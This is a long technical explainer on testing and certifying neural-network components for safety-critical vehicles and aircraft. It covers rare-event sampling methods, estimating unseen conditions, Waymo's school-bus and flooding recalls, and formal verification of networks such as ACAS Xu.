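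The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage turned out to be weak. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether images generated to raise neuron coverage made better tests. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images, and predictions concentrated more heavily on a few classes. Unlike a line of code, which has a defined task, a neuron usually contributes to many predictions, so activating it once reveals little. According to Wiesbrock, such measures can point to systematic errors but do not show whether a network is good enough for its intended use. High neuron coverage also does not show that the data cover the operating conditions, because a test set could activate every neuron without including any images of wet runways.

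### The parameters nobody included

Any coverage figure for an ODD depends on which parameters the team chose to list. Suppose a team's data cover all 1,125 pairs of values for ten parameters with five values each, and the team then adds the make of the sign as an eleventh parameter, also with five values. If all the signs in the data are of one make, the same data now cover only 1,175 of 1,375 pairs, and coverage falls from 100 to 85 per cent. The data could cover at most one fifth of the full combinations of all eleven parameters.

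Experts disagree about such lists. The two German studies describe the same vertical collision-avoidance system, but one ODD extends to 1,500 feet above and below the intruder and 60 seconds before closest approach, and the other to 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) produced a more detailed ODD for airborne collision avoidance than earlier work had. Collision avoidance is an easy case because the network receives only a handful of numbers, whereas a camera picture contains millions and any feature of the scene might matter.

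EASA asks experts to review whether the list of parameters is correct and complete, but accepts that parameters can't describe every possible background in a picture. It therefore also describes a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a whole data set of pictures comes from the intended conditions of use. The estimate must be high for data sets from those conditions and low for others. Engineers can check this with unlabelled pictures, which are much cheaper than labelled ones.

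A discriminator can detect differences that the ODD does not describe, such as an unfamiliar style of airport lighting. But it needs pictures from real use for comparison, and these can lack the same rare conditions as the data under examination. If neither collection contains the one make of sign that the network never recognises, the discriminator will not detect that it is missing.

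## What can be done about hazardous conditions too rare to appear in the data?

Some hazardous conditions are missing from the data because they are rare, such as strong glare, which occurs in about one of every 1,000 encounters in the aircraft braking example. Engineers can simulate these conditions or seek them out, but they still have to turn the results into a failure rate. Other conditions are missing because nobody has thought of them. Engineers can't deliberately test for those, so they have to estimate how often the system will encounter something new and monitor for it in service.

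### Three ways to reach rare failures

Suppose a component fails in one encounter out of a million. The relative error of a measured failure rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so testers must observe about 100 failures to reduce the error to 10 per cent. If they sample encounters at random from real use, they need about 100 million encounters.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and corrects for this afterwards. Testers first write down how often each encounter *x* occurs in use, *P*(*x*). They then choose a second distribution, *q*(*x*), in which dangerous encounters are more common, and draw the test encounters from that. Finally, they weight each failure by the ratio of its true frequency to its frequency in the test:

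$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *n* is the number of test encounters, and *F*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is 1 if the component fails in encounter *i* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose strong glare occurs in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the component fails only in glare, in 1 of every 1,000 of those encounters. Its overall failure rate is then one in a million. If testers draw half of their encounters from glare, glare is 500 times as common in the test as in operation, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. They reach 100 failures after about 200,000 encounters instead of 100 million. Test sets with extra examples of a dangerous class need the same correction, but importance sampling can apply it to any detail of an encounter, such as the exact height of the sun.

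Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score for how close each run came to failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), for example, uses the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive.

For the sign detector, the score could be the number of images out of twelve in which the network misses the sign, with seven misses counting as a failure. Under the binomial model with a miss rate of 0.1, about 11 per cent of encounters have at least three misses. Of those, 23 per cent have at least four, and of those, 17 per cent have at least five. Of the encounters with at least five misses, 13 per cent have at least six, and 9 per cent of those have at least seven. Multiplying the five shares gives the component's failure probability, 5 in 100,000, although none of the shares is below 9 per cent.

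In practice, testers don't know the shares in advance and find them one level at a time:

1. Run *N* random encounters and score them.
2. Set a threshold that only the worst tenth exceed.
3. Make *N* new encounters by slightly altering those in the worst tenth, for instance by moving the sun. Keep an alteration only if the score stays beyond the threshold, and accept unlikely conditions less often than likely ones.
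4. Score the new encounters, move the threshold to their worst tenth, and repeat until it reaches actual failure.
5. Multiply the shares from all levels.

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1. With *N* runs per level, the squared relative error at each level is 0.9/(0.1*N*), or 9/*N*, which adds up to 54/*N* if the six levels are independent. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total. Real tests need more because new encounters are made by altering earlier ones, so they are correlated. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,000 runs per level in its example, which would make 120,000 for six levels.

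Falsification only searches for failures. An algorithm varies the conditions of a simulated run and follows the changes that bring it closer to a failure. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did this by training a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated automated car and make it crash. In one crash, three vehicles boxed the car in when one cut in ahead of it, another changed lanes behind it and the third accelerated. Developers can learn from such a crash, but it doesn't show whether three drivers would ever do this by accident.

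As Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, falsification methods usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. A search that finds no failures also does not bound the failure rate, because the algorithm didn't draw its cases at known frequencies.

| Method | Runs for a rate of one in a million, at 10% relative error | What testers must know first | Result |
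|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random testing | 100 million | How often conditions occur | Failure rate |
| Importance sampling | 200,000 in the glare example | How often conditions occur, and where failures are likely | Failure rate |
| Subset simulation | 32,400 if all runs are independent | How often conditions occur, and how to score closeness to failure | Failure rate |
| Falsification | Does not apply | How to recognise a failure | Examples of failures |

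### The curse of rarity

Feng and colleagues first tried to train their crash-seeking network by ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. It got 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise, and it made no progress. They then removed from the training data the moments when no crash was near, which discarded 80.5 per cent of the simulated drives completely and 99.3 per cent of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data.

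*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains that dangerous events are so rare, and the variables so numerous, that most data contain very little information about them. Common remedies for unbalanced data, such as giving rare classes more weight, usually work up to an imbalance of about 1,000 to 1, but the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to 1. The problem also gets worse as a system improves, because a safer system produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

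Their mathematical argument concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's parameters. Training estimates it by averaging over a batch of examples. If ordinary examples contribute nothing to the average except random noise, and only a share ρ of the examples is informative, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}$$

where σ²<sub>all</sub> is the variance of an estimate that uses the whole batch, and σ²<sub>rare</sub> that of an estimate that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. With one informative example in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large, so training would need a million times as many examples for an equally precise step.

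This result assumes that ordinary examples produce as much noise as rare ones, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true early in training. Later, a network that already handles clear daylight pictures well adjusts only slightly in response to them, so the penalty is probably much smaller. The practical advice still holds, because training on rare cases avoids most of the noise.

Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, warns that a network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. The sign detector's extra training data should likewise include signs that the network only just detected.

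### Measuring a crash rate with fewer tests

Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to measure how often an automated car crashes in ordinary traffic. They simulated traffic from recordings of real driving and used importance sampling to make the other drivers more dangerous.

Importance sampling is hard to apply to a whole drive because the weights of the individual decisions multiply. Suppose each decision has a weight of 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The average squared weight, which determines how many runs a test needs, is 1.04 for one decision. At ten decisions a second, it grows to about 50 after ten seconds and 6.5 million after forty. A few drives with very large weights would then determine the result.

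Feng and colleagues avoided this by letting the simulated vehicles drive normally nearly all the time, which keeps most weights at 1. A neural network picks the few moments when one vehicle might make a dangerous manoeuvre and sets the probability that it does. They trained this network to minimize the variance of the final estimate.

The next table gives the number of tests needed to measure the crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence.

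| Test | Plain random tests | Tests with importance sampling | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

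On the 400 m highway, the car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 drives with dangerous traffic, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in normal traffic. Each crash in the test therefore counted, on average, as about one 20,000th of a crash. After weighting, the rate for each type of crash agreed with the rate from 234 million simulated drives in normal traffic. The same dangerous traffic gave an accurate rate for a second model of automated car, without retraining.

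On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The 30 per cent precision there is less certain, because the researchers had to calculate it from the same 156 or 117 tests. If none of these tests included some rare type of crash with a large weight, the estimate would be too low and the calculated error too small. The researchers could not check this with 25 million drives on a real track.

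An error of this kind occurred in simulation. In one variant, the network learned from drives in the traffic it was controlling. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like progress, but tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the true crash rate. The researchers noticed because they had results from plain simulation for comparison. Most users of the method would not, since its purpose is to avoid running the plain simulation.

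The study also varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road. These are two of the six layers in a common description of driving conditions, which also includes weather and light. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the method to weather, but this would require data on how often each kind of weather occurs and a simulator that realistically models its effects on the sensors.

### When the test misses a whole kind of failure

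Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if *q* is above zero wherever a failure can occur. The glare example meets this requirement because half of the encounters still come from other conditions. But if the component also fails on one encounter in a million in clear daylight, for an unrelated reason, the true failure rate is two in a million.

The test can measure the failure rate in glare very precisely and still be almost useless for other conditions. Only 100,000 of the 200,000 test encounters are outside glare, so the chance that the second kind of failure occurs in any of them is about 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the testers report about half the true failure rate, with a stated error of 10 per cent. If the second kind of failure does occur, it is weighted as 2 failures, a thousand times the weight of one in glare, and raises the estimate to 11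 in a million.

If testers know that failures fall into several separate regions, they can draw extra cases from each. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes methods that find the most likely failure in each region and mix distributions centred on these points. Testers can also use falsification to find failures and centre more distributions on them.

Dietrich and colleagues mix extra dangerous cases with ordinary ones to protect against failure regions that the testers have missed. A share α of the draws comes from a learned failure region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). They tested this on a small simulated drone that must stay between two heights. A million runs, 15 per cent of them from the learned region, gave an upper bound of 1.38 per cent on the failure rate. Plain testing with the same number of runs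 gave a bound of 1.43 per cent, and the true rate was about 1.37 per cent. The learned region missed some of the failures, but the bound still held because the ordinary draws included them.

This protection becomes expensive when failures are very rare. With an accepted risk β that the bound is wrong, their formula can never give a bound lower than

$$\frac{7\,\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

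even if no run fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, with an α of 0.15, testers would need about 10 million runs, over three times as many as a failure-free plain test. A tighter formula might reduce this number, but not to a few thousand. A failure in an unsuspected region turns up only among the ordinary draws, at its ordinary frequency, so ruling it out takes about as many draws as plain testing. Importance sampling therefore saves work only on failures whose location the testers roughly know.

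Subset simulation depends on the score in the same way. It works if every failure has near misses that lead towards it. There are no near misses for the unusual make of sign that the network never recognises, because changing the make takes an encounter directly from almost no misses to twelve. Altering encounters with glare step by step would not lead to this failure.

Wang and colleagues tried to get better scores from data by rating each input on how close it lies, in a network's internal representation, to known failures. They tested this on 100 pictures of handwritten digits, measuring how often random disturbances made the network misread them. The reference rate, from a million disturbances per picture, was 0.40 per cent. The new method also gave 0.40 per cent with each of the five best scores, while classical subset simulation gave 0.96 per cent because its threshold counted harmless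 cases as failures.

That is a large improvement, but a rate of 0.40 per cent is not rare. About 25,000 plain runs would measure it to within 10 per cent, so the experiment does not show that the method works at one in a million. The method also needs labelled failures to begin with, and may miss kinds of failure not among them. The accompanying guarantee only limits overestimates. At 95 per cent confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. A safety case needs a limit on how far the true probability can exceed the estimate.

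### When the simulation is wrong

Even a perfect sampling method measures only the failure rate in the simulator. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, importance sampling reproduced the crash rate of plain simulation, but the crash rate on real roads could still differ. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as they do under *P*, the true rate of the resulting crashes is twice the estimate. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can make a vehicle look either safer or less safe than it is.

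Dietrich and colleagues compared two simulations to measure how much one wrong number can matter. They began with a set of distances and speeds from which a car that can decelerate at 8 m/s² should always be able to brake without hitting the car ahead. The collision rate in this model was zero. They then reduced the deceleration to 3 m/s², typical of highway driving, and simulated 100 million starts from the same set. The cars collided in 0.845 per cent of them, or about 1 in 118. A designer who had used only the first model could have run any number of simulations without seeing a collision.

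Simulated glare or rain may also not affect a network in the same way as real glare or rain. If the braking system's network missed 8 per cent of simulated images but 10 per cent of real ones, the component would, under the binomial model, fail more than four times as often in real encounters as in simulated ones.

Engineers can measure a gap like this without waiting for the component to fail, because misses in single images are common. About 1,800 independent real images are enough to distinguish a miss rate of 0.08 from one of 0.1, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting the simulator and a 10 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting it. The images have to come from the condition being studied, because good agreement in daylight is weak evidence of good agreement in glare.

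A network can miss the same share of simulated and real images for different reasons, so equal averages are not enough to validate the simulator. It might miss 10 per cent of each, for example, because of unnatural edges in the simulated images and dirt on the lens in the real ones. Engineers can check for this by recreating real encounters in the simulator and seeing whether the network misses the same images. Pictures from an image generator need the same check, because a generator trained on few photographs of a sign in strong glare has little basis for producing more.

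### Estimating how much is still unseen

For conditions that nobody has listed, there is no *P* to draw from. Testers can still estimate how often the system will meet one, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. They sort all observations into types and count the types that they have seen exactly once. The estimated probability that the next observation belongs to a new type is

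$$\hat u = \frac{n_1}{n}$$

where *n*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* the number of observations.

An observation's type is absent from the rest of the collection only if that type was seen exactly once. This is true of *n*₁ of the *n* observations, so *n*₁/*n* is the share that would have been new, given all the others.

Suppose reviewers examine 20,000 encounters with signs and note anything unusual, such as a sign with a bird on it or one behind a parked vehicle. They find 40 kinds of unusual encounter that occurred only once. The estimated rate of encounters involving something new is then 40/20,000, or about one in 500. If 15 other kinds occurred exactly twice, the standard error is √(40 + 2 × 15)/20,000, or about 0.0004.

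Most new situations are harmless, so this is not a failure rate. But to stay within its limit of 2 failures in 10,000 encounters, the component could fail in at most one in ten new situations, even if it never failed in a familiar one. Engineers could test this by withholding all examples of some unusual types from training and measuring how often the network fails on them.

The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort the encounters. It is 1 if they treat every encounter as its own type and 0 if they use only "day" and "night". It also leaves out anything they don't record, such as the make of the sign, and it holds only if the encounters are independent and come from the conditions of use. Even if the estimate is zero, new types could still appear in up to about 3 of every 20,000 encounters under the zero-failure rule.

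In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) test a network that detects obstacles in front of freight trains. They derive classes of input from the mathematics of the trained network's layers rather than from human categories, then use statistical tests to bound the remaining error probability. They argue that this is essential for showing that the tests have covered the network thoroughly. It makes the sorting less arbitrary, but a network that cannot tell an unfamiliar obstacle from the track bed may put both in the same class, and testers would then have no reason to look for that obstacle.

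### The heavy-tail argument

In 2018, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that if the surprises self-driving cars meet have a heavy tail, developers may not be able to make the cars safe by driving them, recording every surprise and fixing it until hardly any new ones appear. A heavy tail means that a large share of the surprises belong to types that are each extremely rare.

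The following invented figures show the effect. In both columns, the system meets one surprise per 100 encounters, and its developers permanently fix every type of surprise that occurs during 100,000 encounters.

| | 100 types, each once in 10,000 encounters | 100,000 types, each once in 10 million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types found and fixed | Practically all 100 | 995 |
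| Types seen exactly once | Practically none | 990 |
| Rate of surprises afterwards | Practically zero | 1 in 101 encounters |

In the second column, the developers make almost a thousand fixes but reduce the rate by only 1 per cent, and halving it would take about 7 million encounters. The Good–Turing estimate is practically 0 in the first case and 0.0099 in the second, so a team can tell which case it is in by tracking this estimate as its data grow.

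Liu and Feng reply that the shape of the distribution is not essential, and that the real difficulty is how rare dangerous situations are among so many variables. They are right about measuring a failure rate, because both columns start with the same rate and need the same number of tests. But the shape does determine whether a plan to fix surprises one by one will work.

One improvement can deal with many types of rare hazard at once. A car that brakes for any large object on the road does not need separate fixes for sofas, ladders and horses. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. They see promise in large language and vision models that can reason about situations missing from the driving data, though they caution that these models still make things up. Developers can measure how far such general improvements help by testing the system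 on types of hazard held back from training.

Koopman's argument also covers all surprises, only some of which are dangerous. If the system handles 999 out of 1,000 surprises safely, the second column leaves about one failure per 100,000 encounters, which would meet the sign detector's limit. That rate would be far too high for a driverless car if each failure could kill someone.

### A stopped school bus

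In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to do this. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains how a new fault appeared in service.

The cars also had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software update released on 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

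Waymo traced the fault to this behaviour in October, after its cars had begun to pass school buses more often. The first known case was on 22 September. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and declared a recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

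Waymo was driving two million miles a week in 2025, so its fleet covered about 17 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or 1.4 million miles per citation. The fault was more common than that, because the first known case did not lead to a citation. But if citations had been the only sign of the fault, a million-mile road test of the new software would have had about an even chance of missing it.

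After a change to one function, two others interacted in a new way. School buses were already a listed condition, so a count of new types of encounter would not have given a warning. Evidence from earlier versions of the software could not reveal the interaction, but a simulated school bus stop might have, if it had been repeated for every release and continued until the bus drove off.

The update did not end the problem. *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, in Transport Topics, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet. But on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus for a different reason. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading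 Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

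Waymo responded differently when, on 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for four years. On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, while it developed a permanent remedy. Narrowing the ODD in this way reduces service in bad weather but takes effect at once. It requires forecasts and maps good enough to keep them away from the water, but no data on how the cars behave in floods.

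## Can mathematical proof cover inputs that were never tested?

However well engineers choose their tests, they can try only a finite number of inputs. But a trained network is a fixed formula, and mathematicians can sometimes prove a statement about all of a formula's values at once. To verify a network is to prove that

$$f(x) \in T \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

where *f* is the network, *S* a stated set of inputs and *T* the set of acceptable outputs.

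For example, suppose a tiny network takes one input *x* between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Engineers want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, but this only proves that the sum is at most 2. If they split the input range at zero, one of the neurons always outputs 0 in each half, so two short calculations prove that the sum is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

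Verifiers are programs that do this for larger networks. They calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. They produce a proof or a counterexample, or they run out of time. Each split can double the work, and *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) notes that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case.

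### One picture or a whole region

For a camera network, *S* is usually the set of all pictures in which no pixel differs from one test picture by more than a stated amount. A proof for this set, called a proof of local robustness, guarantees a perturbation margin for that one picture.

If a network has only a few inputs, *S* can be a region in physical units, such as all intruding aircraft within a certain distance and angle. Engineers can cover the whole ODD with such regions. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 ranges gives 3.2 million boxes, few enough to check one by one. But even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 inputs, and dividing each into just two ranges gives about 10⁹²⁵ boxes, too many to check.

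### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The best-known networks with few inputs come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its designers calculated the best advice for millions of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for most aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in about 2.4 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft.

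*Reluplex* (2017) points out that earlier tests with 1.5 million simulated encounters could not prove that these networks had no faults. By the rule of three, even 1.5 million encounters without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below 2 in a million. The paper introduced a verifier and used it to check ten properties. One property is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges.

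However, a proof covers only the stated property. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the lookup table. The networks matched it in 92 to 99 per cent of the states that require no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that do. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as a strong turn instead of a weak one, but proving the ten properties would not have revealed the differences.

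### Using the lookup table as the specification

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, therefore set a stricter requirement, which is that the system must always agree with the table. They achieved this by combining networks with a small part of the table:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table.
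2. For each box, try to prove that any advice the network can give inside it is also the table's advice at one of the corners.
3. Store the table entries for every box where the proof fails.
4. In flight, check first whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the network.

They tried this for aircraft at fixed speeds with no vertical separation left, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast verifier that calculates approximate bounds settled most of them in about 15 minutes. Exact verifiers needed another 48 to 63 hours for the rest, most of which were in regions where the system orders an avoidance turn. Covering all speeds would require 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many, and would take eight to ten months at the same pace.

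A much faster method works if the system rounds its inputs to the grid of the table. The network then receives only a finite number of inputs, and engineers can run it on all of them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for a simplified horizontal system with 2.2 million states and a simplified vertical system with 36.5 million. At the speeds they measured, running the network on every state would take less than a minute for the horizontal system and about half an hour for the vertical one.

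Their networks agreed with the table in 99.65 and 97.77 per cent of states on average. The combined systems, which also store the exceptions, take up 4.8 and 223 megabytes, while a version based only on tables needs at least four gigabytes. A combined system matches the table at every grid point however poor its network is, because a worse network only adds stored exceptions. The networks were also trained and tested on the same data, which would be a serious mistake for a sign detector but is acceptable here because the data contain every input that the network will ever receive.

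The guarantee does not cover the errors that rounding introduces into real positions. The horizontal system rounds the direction of the intruder to one of 41 values. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. That shifts the position of an intruder at a distance of 5,000 feet by about 390 feet. The proof by boxes avoids this problem because it covers the space between the grid points. The simplified systems are also far smaller than the real one. The simplified horizontal system has about 54,000 states per network, while Christensen and colleagues estimate 1.2 billion for the real system.

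Even perfect agreement with the table does not prove that aircraft never collide, because they move and receive new advice every second. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) examines whether any starting position can end in a collision. According to Christensen and colleagues, earlier work had proved properties of this kind for the simplified systems.

Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is needed. They compress the table with binary decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns once and exactly reproduce the advice at every grid point. Where a complete table of right answers exists, compressing it may be simpler than using a network. A sign detector has no such table, so engineers cannot compress one, check the network against it or fall back on it.

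### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The latest annual competition for verifiers tested 13 tools on problems of very different sizes. The table gives three of the 30 problem sets described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Problems | Average time limit per problem |
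|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 8 minutes |
| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

The tools were tried on networks of these sizes, but they cannot reliably solve the problems for all of them. Even a successful proof for a network of 138 million parameters would typically cover only small changes to a single photograph.

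Verifiers can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes a set of problems designed to expose faulty tools. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds its results. When an output is close to the limit set by a property, rounding can change the answer. The organisers tightened their rules for such cases in 2026 but acknowledge that the problem remains. A safety case therefore needs evidence about the verifier and the final software as well as the proof.

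### Proving most inputs and sampling the rest

If a proof covers most inputs, testers can concentrate on the remainder. Suppose the remainder makes up a share *w* of the inputs met in use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the overall failure probability is below τ, Ray and Thakkar calculate that testers need

$$n \ge \frac{3w}{\tau}$$

failure-free samples from the remainder. This is the rule of three with a less strict limit, because a failure in the remainder counts only *w* times as much overall. For a target of one failure in a billion, the numbers are as follows.

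| Share of inputs not covered by the proof | Failure-free samples needed |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0 |

Ray and Thakkar calculated these figures on paper, and their tool analyses ordinary programs with whole-number inputs. The calculation assumes that testers know exactly how often each input occurs. If the remainder made up 1 in 100,000 inputs instead of 1 in a million, the 3,000 samples would support a limit of one failure in 100 million, which is ten times too high.

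Testers who don't know the remainder's share of inputs can estimate it from records of use. If none of 95,000 independent recorded inputs falls in the remainder, its share is below about 3.2 in 100,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If another 95,000 samples, all drawn from the remainder, then produce no failures, the overall failure probability is at most one in a billion, although the two bounds together guarantee only 90 per cent confidence. This takes 190,000 samples in total, far more than 3,000 but far fewer than 3 billion.

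The recorded inputs need no labels, because testers only have to check whether the proof covers them. Samples of the inputs it does not cover are harder to obtain. Because these inputs are rare, they would have to come from a simulator, in the same proportions as they occur in use.

The share of inputs that a network gets wrong must also be measured by how often those inputs occur in use, not by the number of states. The horizontal network of Christensen and colleagues was wrong in 0.35 per cent of states, but those states could make up a much larger or smaller share of real encounters.

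Zhao and colleagues instead use proofs as one reason for confidence before operational testing begins. In conservative Bayesian inference, higher initial confidence reduces the number of failure-free encounters needed, but local proofs around a few thousand pictures are weak grounds for that confidence.

### Adding up reliability cell by cell

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine local evidence with frequencies of use in a single estimate. Their method adds up failure rates in the same way as a failure budget for condition classes, but over far smaller cells of the input space. It has four steps:

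1. Measure the smallest distance between two examples with different right answers, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have only one right answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the collected data.
3. Estimate the error rate in each cell by sampling at random inside it. A verifier can help here by proving part of a cell correct.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, add up the results and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

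Errors have to be measured against the right answer. Dong and colleagues point out that a network that answers "dog" to every picture is useless, even though it is perfectly robust because its answer never changes.

They demonstrated the method on points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells. The weights raised the estimated failure probability from 0.30 per cent to 0.49 per cent, because the errors lay in a part of the square where inputs were common. On ordinary test data, however, the network was wrong 1.8 per cent of the time, nearly four times the weighted estimate.

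One possible reason for the gap is how the method treats cells that contain no data. It takes the network's most frequent answer in such a cell as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell gets a perfect score for it. The upper bound is also doubtful, because the published value is 0.49 per cent but the published formula and variance give 0.88 per cent. The column labelled variance may contain standard deviations, which would explain the difference.

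With pictures, there are too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the frequencies from those. They examine only a random selection of cells around pictures they already have. This makes the calculation feasible but loses the main advantage of a proof, because a condition missing from the data has no cell. The unusual make of sign that a network never recognises, if absent from the data, would add nothing to the estimated failure rate.

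Dong and colleagues applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, and to a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. For both vehicles, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses pictures deliberately altered to cause errors. Adversarial training improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. For the ground vehicle, it reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a large loss can make the component less reliable overall.

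In a test on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary test pictures from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent but lowered the failure rate estimated from the cells. The method treats all disturbances within a cell as equally likely. If a real camera hardly ever produces them, the network with the lower estimated failure rate could be the more dangerous one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs in a cell should ideally vary as they do in reality, for instance with the lighting.

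### Why a proof about pixels is not a proof about fog

The same problem affects certified perturbation sizes. Proofs for colour photographs typically allow each pixel to change by between 1 and 8 levels of brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. Fog changes pixels by far more, and in a regular pattern. A standard approximation for the brightness of an object at distance *d* is

$$I_{\text{fog}} = t\,I + (1-t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-3d/V}$$

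where *I* is its brightness in clear air, *A* the brightness of the fog and *V* the visibility.

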